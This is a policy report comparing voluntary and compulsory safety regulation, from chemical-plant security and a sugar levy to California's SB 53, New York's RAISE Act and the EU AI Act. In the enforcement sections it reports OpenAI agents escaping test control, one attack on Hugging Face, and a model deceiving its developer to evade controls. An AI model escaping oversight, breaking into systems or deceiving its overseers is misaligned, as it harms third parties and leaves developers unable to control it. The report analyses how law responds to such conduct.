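Most of the dangerous sites belonged to companies outside the association. In 2003 GAO, Congress's audit office, reported that the association's members ran about 1,000 facilities, roughly 7% of those that had to file accident plans under the Clean Air Act, which implies a total of about 14,000. By 2005 about 1,100 facilities were in a voluntary scheme in which outsiders confirmed that each had made the physical improvements it had planned, according to GAO, but nobody knew how well the rest were protected.

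The association's share of the danger may have been larger than 7% if its members ran many of the biggest plants. But terrorists can pick their target, so good fences at one plant may only send them to another. Compulsory screening by every DNA supplier is still a proposal, but Congress acted on chemical plants in 2006, and the resulting programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, began the next year.

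The compulsory programme came to cover about 3,300 high-risk sites, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. Even if these included all 1,100 sites from the voluntary scheme, that scheme had not reached about two-thirds of them. The Department of Homeland Security said that facilities increased their security measures by almost 60% under the programme. That figure is the government's own, and it measures precautions rather than prevented attacks, which are harder to count.

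Congress had to renew the programme periodically. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409–1 for a two-year extension, but a motion to take up the bill failed in the Senate, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). The programme expired on 28 July. According to the *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet* from CISA, which ran the programme, the agency could no longer inspect plants, make them report their chemicals or require them to follow their own security plans. It could only encourage them to maintain their security.

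Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that the roughly 100 inspectors turned to a separate voluntary programme. Plants also lost a check they could not do themselves. CISA had been comparing about 9,000 names a month with the government's list of suspected terrorists, and over the years had identified more than ten people with possible ties to terrorism. Four months after the lapse, CISA estimated that plants had decided on access for some 36,000 employees without this check.

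Almost half a year after the lapse, 3E reported that the extension had still not passed. A lapse like this would be a good test of whether companies keep up their security when the law no longer requires it, but the inspectors, who were best placed to find out, had lost the power to inspect.

### Which firms wanted a binding rule

The chemical association did urge Congress to make every chemical facility assess and fix its weaknesses, and to give the Department of Homeland Security strong enforcement powers, according to EHS Today's *Government Has Failed to Assess Terrorist Threat to Chemical Plants*. At the same time, it led the opposition to a bill by Senator Jon Corzine that would also have required plants to switch to safer chemicals where possible and keep smaller stocks of dangerous ones, as ISHN's *How vulnerable are U.S. chemical plants to terrorist attacks?* explains.

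The law the association wanted would have made other companies bear costs that its members already bore, whereas Corzine's bill would have changed how its members made their products. The association later defended the federal programme because it set goals and let each plant decide how to meet them. Support for a common rule extended beyond the largest producers. When the programme was about to lapse, associations of specialty chemical makers and of chemical distributors also pressed for its renewal. MCAC's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess* (2023) reports the distributors' support.

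On the power grid, the body that wrote the voluntary rules had itself asked Congress for enforceable ones before the blackout.

The drinks industry was more divided. Companies predicted lost profits and jobs when the government announced the levy. Jones and colleagues later interviewed 14 senior people from food and drink companies, supermarkets and related businesses. Many accepted that the levy had created a level playing field, where companies that cut sugar did not lose out to competitors that didn't. This made one supermarket interviewee "really quite pro government intervention". Others resented a levy on an industry that was already reducing sugar, and several blamed lobbying for the exemption of milk drinks. Three people refused to take part, and the interviewees may have been guarded with public health researchers.

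In 2025 the government proposed lowering the levy's threshold from 5 grams to 4. Drinks makers, many of whom had changed their recipes to get under 5, accused it of "moving the goalposts" and argued that most drinks between 4 and 5 grams were already at the technical limit. The government settled on 4.5 grams, delayed the change by nine months and promised to leave the levy alone for the rest of the Parliament.

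Carmakers behaved similarly when they kept their promise on automatic brakes and then sued over a stricter rule. Firms that have already paid for a safety measure tend to support a law that makes everyone else pay for it too, and to resist a law that goes further. The first kind of law can still be good, since it binds the firms that had held out. But if AI companies ask for a law close to their current practice, that is little evidence of how they would react to a stricter one.

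### What compliance cost, and who could afford it

One drinks manufacturer told Jones and colleagues that it had spent £500,000 showing the Treasury that it owed nothing, because companies had to report their drinks whether or not they were liable. That cost would be a tenth of a penny a litre for a company selling 500 million litres, but 50p a litre, more than twice the levy, for one selling a million. A small company would have simpler systems and lower costs, but the calculation shows why the government exempted manufacturers that sell less than a million litres a year.

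The damage to larger companies was brief. Jones and colleagues cite earlier research that found that the stock market reacted badly to the announcement for two days, and that the companies' British turnover fell but had recovered by the time the levy began. The interviewees complained that product development and consumer testing were expensive, but described few lasting harms. Two years' notice helped the soft drinks makers, but cafés and restaurant chains found it too short because the tax authority left some of their questions about milk-based drinks unanswered.

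Utilities were in an easier position, since the 2005 law lets them recover prudent spending on compliance from their customers. The law also excludes local lines, which keeps many of the smallest utilities largely outside it. The specialty chemical makers' association has many small members, so its plea for renewal is some evidence that the security rules were bearable. The evidence is weak because firms that had closed or given up their dangerous chemicals would no longer have been there to complain.

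When Denmark banned industrial trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease, small companies appear to have found it harder than large ones to change their recipes, according to *The effectiveness of mandatory v. voluntary food reformulation policies* (Gressier, Frost and colleagues, 2025), a review of 71 studies from around the world. Large companies complained that they are easier for inspectors to check than their small competitors. Gressier and colleagues suggest technical advice for companies without their own laboratories, which would help them comply without weakening the standard.

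### Where the compulsory rules fell short

A sharp threshold encourages companies to cut sugar to just below it and stop there. The share of drinks bought by British households, by volume, with between 4.5 and 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres rose from 2% before the levy to 10% afterwards. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 4.5 grams will probably have a similar result. Brogaard and Vyas estimate that the 2028 changes, including the end of the milk exemption, will remove 0.3 calories per person per day, compared with 18 for the original levy.

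Oddly, their model also predicts that sugar from soft drinks would fall less if companies changed their recipes. It would fall by about 2.1% if none did, because higher prices would push some shoppers towards diet drinks, but by only 1.1% if companies reformulated 65% of the newly taxed drinks, as the government assumes. A maker that trims a drink from 4.9 grams to 4.4 avoids the tax, so the price stays the same and its customers have no reason to switch.

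The levy has also done less to reduce childhood obesity, its wider purpose, than to cut sugar. In 2024–25, 10.5% of four- and five-year-olds in England were living with obesity, the highest figure since measurement began in 2006 apart from the pandemic peak. The figure might have been higher still without the levy, and hospital admissions to remove children's decayed teeth fell by 12% relative to what researchers expected. But drinks are only a small part of children's diets, and companies had little reason to change the rest.

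Compulsory food standards generally did better than voluntary ones in the review by Gressier and colleagues. All ten studies of how compulsory standards affected the composition of foods found an improvement, while 62% of the results for voluntary targets were successes. In New York City, a year-long education campaign did not change the share of restaurants cooking with trans fats, so the city banned the fats. Studies of the bans in New York State and Denmark linked them to a fall of 4.3% to 6.2% in deaths from cardiovascular disease. A similar study in Austria found no benefit, possibly because more Austrians were smoking.

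These comparisons have weaknesses. Most of the studies could not separate the effect of a standard from other policies in force at the time, and trans fats are easier to replace than salt or sugar. Fast-food restaurants in four Latin American cities removed trans fats before any law required it, perhaps because international chains were changing their recipes everywhere.

Compulsory standards did not bring full compliance either. Three years after South Africa's salt limits took effect, 72% of sampled products met them. Argentina had higher compliance, at 85% when its law began and 90% four years later, but its limits were easier to meet. The government took them from a voluntary agreement that food companies had helped design, and many products already met them.

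Argentina's experience shows a problem with turning the White House accord into law unchanged. Copying a voluntary standard into law binds the firms that had ignored it but requires nothing new of those that already followed it. Argentina could at least correct the mistake without the companies' consent, and in 2018 it lowered the salt limits for meat and starchy foods by 5%.

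## What AI law now requires of companies that volunteer nothing

As of December 2026, no US federal statute requires AI developers to test a frontier model before releasing it. California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and European Union law requires developers that sell their most powerful models in the EU to assess and reduce severe risks, whether or not they have signed a pledge or joined an industry body. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Older laws against deception, negligence and public nuisance apply to AI developers as they do to any other business.

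### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

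The act counts the computing operations used in every stage of training. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's main training run and 2 × 10²⁵ for later reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), the total exceeds the act's threshold.

Whatever its revenue, every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a model on release, such as the languages it supports and its intended uses. The developer must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks, or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

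A large frontier developer must also:

- write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics, such as its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its use of outside evaluators
- publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, including how far outsiders took part
- send the state a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses
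- publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with its reasons

The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. By August 2026, Anthropic was taking in that much revenue about every eight minutes. The act sets no fine for smaller frontier developers, although the state could try to use its general unfair competition law against them.

The act defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A developer must report a loss of control or a theft of model weights if it kills or injures someone. The developer must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the act limits to dangers on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The only category that requires no harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must materially raise the risk of a catastrophe,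 and behaviour that a test was designed to elicit does not count.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, but nobody was killed or injured. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, regards that as a mistake.

An earlier version of the bill might have covered more. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed risk assessments for internal models from the public reports. An earlier Assembly analysis describes a draft that would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. The enacted law requires a company only to describe its approach to using outsiders, so a framework that explained why the company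 used none would arguably comply.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Hochul had objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act into line with California's law.

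The two laws use the same size thresholds and the same definition of a critical safety incident. Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, however, a developer has only 72 hours to report an incident once it has good reason to believe that one has occurred. This deadline would not have applied to a break-in that falls outside the definition.

New York's biggest addition is a supervisory office in the Department of Financial Services. The office will enforce registration, collect the reports and write further rules, a general power that SB 53 gives no California agency. The New York office may also ask for more information than the act lists. Large developers will pay its costs. Each must also file a statement naming its main owners, and owes $1,000 for each day it fails to do so.

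| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Training threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ for the strictest duties |
| Revenue threshold | $500 million for most duties | $500 million for most duties | None |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
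| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The company must document the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of free open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork.

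The act imposes stricter duties on models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, the provider has to test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of annual revenue at its August pace would be about $2 billion.

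The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies and campaign groups. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs can cite the code as evidence that it complies with the act.

Meta announced that month that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Article 55 and the maximum fine still apply to Meta, but the company has to show by other means that it complies. The Commission has warned that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information. When it sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments a company made under the code.

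A company that refuses therefore loses some convenience and perhaps some leniency, but the underlying duties still apply to it. By contrast, a company that stayed out of the White House accord took on no duties.

Signing the code would also make it easier for a regulator to prove that a company reported a serious cybersecurity breach late. The code gives signers five days to report, while the act requires other companies to report "without undue delay". The law limits this disadvantage by requiring companies that don't sign to produce their own evidence that their methods are adequate.

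### Laws that set a standard and laws that require a plan

A law can require a specific result, such as the American rule that cars' automatic brakes must avoid a collision at up to 62 mph. It can also let the company choose the result and require a plan for reaching it. The regulation scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lazer called this management-based regulation in 2003. They thought it most useful when firms differ widely and regulators cannot easily measure the outcome, and both are largely true of frontier AI.

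SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a plan, but neither sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe or names a test that a model must pass. Article 55 of the EU AI Act is more demanding because it requires a company to reduce systemic risks regardless of its plan. But the act sets no level of acceptable risk, and the EU's code of practice lets each signer propose its own.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend California's approach. They argue that AI changes so fast that detailed rules might lock in bad policy, while waiting could leave the public unprotected. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose evidence that the state can check. They accept that California still needs better evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers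 has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

A company can avoid breaking its framework by making it vague. Suppose one company promises in its framework to run 20 named tests before each release, and another promises "appropriate testing". Each releases ten models in a year and skips the same important test on two of them. The first company has broken its framework twice and could owe California $2 million, while the second has probably not broken its framework at all. A lawyer will recommend the vague wording, even to a company that intends to run all 20 tests.

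Scholars have described this problem in other fields. Kimberly Krawiec argued in 2003 that American law encouraged "cosmetic compliance" by treating companies with internal compliance programmes more leniently, despite little evidence that the programmes reduced misconduct. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that employers responded to ambiguous civil rights laws by creating offices and policies that looked like compliance, and that judges later accepted these as evidence of fair treatment. Judges could come to treat AI frameworks the same way. If phrases such as "may consider" remain normal in these frameworks, an attorney general will struggle to persuade a court that one company's vague framework falls short.

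In 1982 the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, a regulator approves them, and breaking them is an offence. SB 53 requires companies to write rules and penalises them for breaking them, but it does not require a regulator to approve the rules. A company can also lawfully weaken its rules, because the act does not require a new framework to be as strict as the old one. The act was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. It required Anthropic to publish the change and its reasons, which the company did the same day.

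Compulsory plans can still do some good. In a 2007 study, the economist Lori Bennear found that factories in American states that made them write plans for reducing toxic waste cut their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere, although the difference disappeared after about six years. Writing the plan may have led managers to notice cheap improvements, which would eventually run out. A similar effect at AI companies would help most at those that had never assessed their risks properly, but it might not make a company delay a valuable model.

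New York has more tools than California for dealing with vagueness. Its act requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, a phrase missing from California's law, and the new office could make rules on how much detail is enough. Illinois has gone further on checking with SB 315, passed in 2026, the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). But these auditors, like the chemical industry's certifiers, cannot strengthen a weak plan.

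### Breaking a public promise

The FTC can treat a broken safety promise as deception if the promise was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. Suppose two laboratories each test a dangerous model on a badly isolated network, and both models escape. One had told its customers that it isolates every test and watches it constantly, and the other had told them nothing. Both were equally careless, but the FTC could pursue only the first for deception. If deception were the only law that applied, a careless company would be safest making no promises.

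California's case against OpenAI shows how a prosecutor uses such promises. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

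OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The objection has some force if other laboratories have had similar escapes. A company that publishes more about its methods and accidents also gives prosecutors more material to quote.

Bonta also asks the court to declare OpenAI's testing a public nuisance, meaning an activity that endangers a whole community. A laboratory that had never made a statement about safety could face the same claim. The FTC can act against practices that are unfair but not deceptive, if they cause substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

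The penalties depend heavily on how the court counts violations. Bonta wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the court counted 80 escapes as 80 violations by each of two defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct and change how it operates. Complying with a court order about testing could cost more than any fine.

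The FTC usually cannot fine a company for breaking the general ban on deception until the company violates an earlier order, after which each violation can cost more than $50,000. A company's first case over a broken pledge might therefore end in an order without a fine.

### Harm, product liability and government contracts

Someone hurt by a careless developer can sue for negligence even if the developer promised nothing. American courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses, so a company that spends a month repairing its systems after a break-in might have a harder case than someone with a physical injury. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also fits AI break-ins poorly, because it punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and an AI model can enter one that nobody at its developer meant it to reach.

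Europe is about to make some of these cases easier. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised directive on product liability, which treats software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective product will not have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive covers products that go on the market after that date. Only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position.

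To show what a reasonable developer does, someone suing an American developer over a missing safeguard may also cite the White House accord and the frameworks that SB 53 makes other companies publish. How useful the frameworks are as evidence depends on how specific they are.

Governments can also set conditions when they buy AI, much as the United States does for federally funded buyers of synthetic DNA. Even a supplier that volunteers nothing takes on these duties when it signs the contract, and if it knowingly lies about meeting them, it can owe the federal government three times the government's losses. But the conditions reach only companies that want the business, and a government can also use its buying power to loosen a company's limits, as the Pentagon tried to do when it pressed Anthropic to drop two limits on military use. In such a dispute, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly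 conflicts with the developer's contract with the federal government.

### Enforcement up to early December 2026

American regulators have so far relied mostly on consumer protection law. On 1 June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm that it attributed to ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). Eight more state attorneys general sued the company in October. These cases concern what a chatbot told its users, and the break-ins that alarmed Washington raise different questions.

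The FTC confirmed on 30 September, one day after the White House accord, that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies (Ruberry 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The timing was probably a coincidence, since the New York Post reported that the investigation had been under way for months (Keith 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). In October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas for marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. That list suggests that the agency was comparing what the companies said with what they did. It had not said whether it had found any violation.

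Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, before California sued. The state alleges in its complaint that the company answered with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and published detailed technical reports. SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Under a broader definition, the state could have received a report on each escape without needing a subpoena.

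No penalty under SB 53 appears to have been made public in the law's first eleven months, and no court had ruled on California's claims against OpenAI by early December.

The European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January over the summer's break-ins, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission had sent each company two requests for information and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, whether any affected European organisations, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. It was still assessing the replies on 6 December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic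 replies as probes loom* (2026).

The main legal question is whether the act covers tests. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about its reach. A company could argue that the exemption covers an escape from a laboratory test. The Commission could answer that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from the "development" of their models as well as from their sale and use, and that only one of the two OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. The Commission's position looks stronger for the model that was already on sale. If it loses on the unreleased one, the period before release, when a model is most dangerous, may fall outside the only one of the three laws with large fines.

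### Developers and models that the laws miss

SB 53 places its heavier duties on frontier developers whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous calendar year, but revenue is a poor measure of danger for a laboratory that sells nothing. Suppose a new company raises $10 billion from investors and trains a model with 10²⁷ operations, ten times California's threshold, but has no customers. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would need no safety framework and could not owe SB 53's fine. It would also have no model on the European market. A company that first passes $500 million in 2026 will not have the heavier duties until 2027.

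A company that adapts someone else's model may also escape these requirements. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power the company itself used, and a small firm that downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards uses very little. In Europe, the Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original training computation.

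The laws require little public disclosure about models that a company uses only internally. In California and New York, the full transparency report is due when a company makes a model available to outsiders. Until then, the public can read the company's framework, but the risk summaries go to the state and are exempt from public records requests. A company that wants to submit these summaries on a schedule other than every three months needs approval from New York's office, but only has to inform California. Neither law requires a company to monitor a model during training.

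Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI wants the state to amend SB 53 so that companies must monitor models in training or evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security. The rule would bind OpenAI and every competitor, including those that never signed a pledge, but it would be close to what OpenAI says it already does.

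These laws can be harder to enforce against developers in other countries. California's definition has no geographical limit, but a judgment against a company with no office or assets in the United States would be hard to collect. New York's law covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. The EU requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in Europe, and the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but the order can't cover copies that people have already downloaded.

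The laws therefore bind a company such as Meta, which has large revenue and European customers, even if it signs no voluntary commitments. Alibaba's group revenue exceeds California's threshold, so the requirements tied to that threshold would also apply to it if it trained a large enough model. The laws apply least to a laboratory with no customers, a firm that modifies downloaded models, or a foreign developer that gives its models away.

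### Bills pending on 6 December 2026

At the end of November, Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act, and Lori Trahan was still rewriting it. If it doesn't pass before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again. President Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In September, a bipartisan group of state attorneys general, including Bonta, had urged Congress to regulate large AI developers immediately, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

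California has no pending bill to amend SB 53, because its legislative session ended on 30 November and the new legislature does not meet until 7 December, so OpenAI's proposal would need a new bill. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, which gives legislators an early chance to revisit the thresholds. In New York, the next changes are more likely to come from the new office's rules than from the legislature.

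On 4 September Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws, called on the leading companies to negotiate a common agreement on the pace of development, with outsiders verifying that each company kept to it. They said the agreement would not replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.
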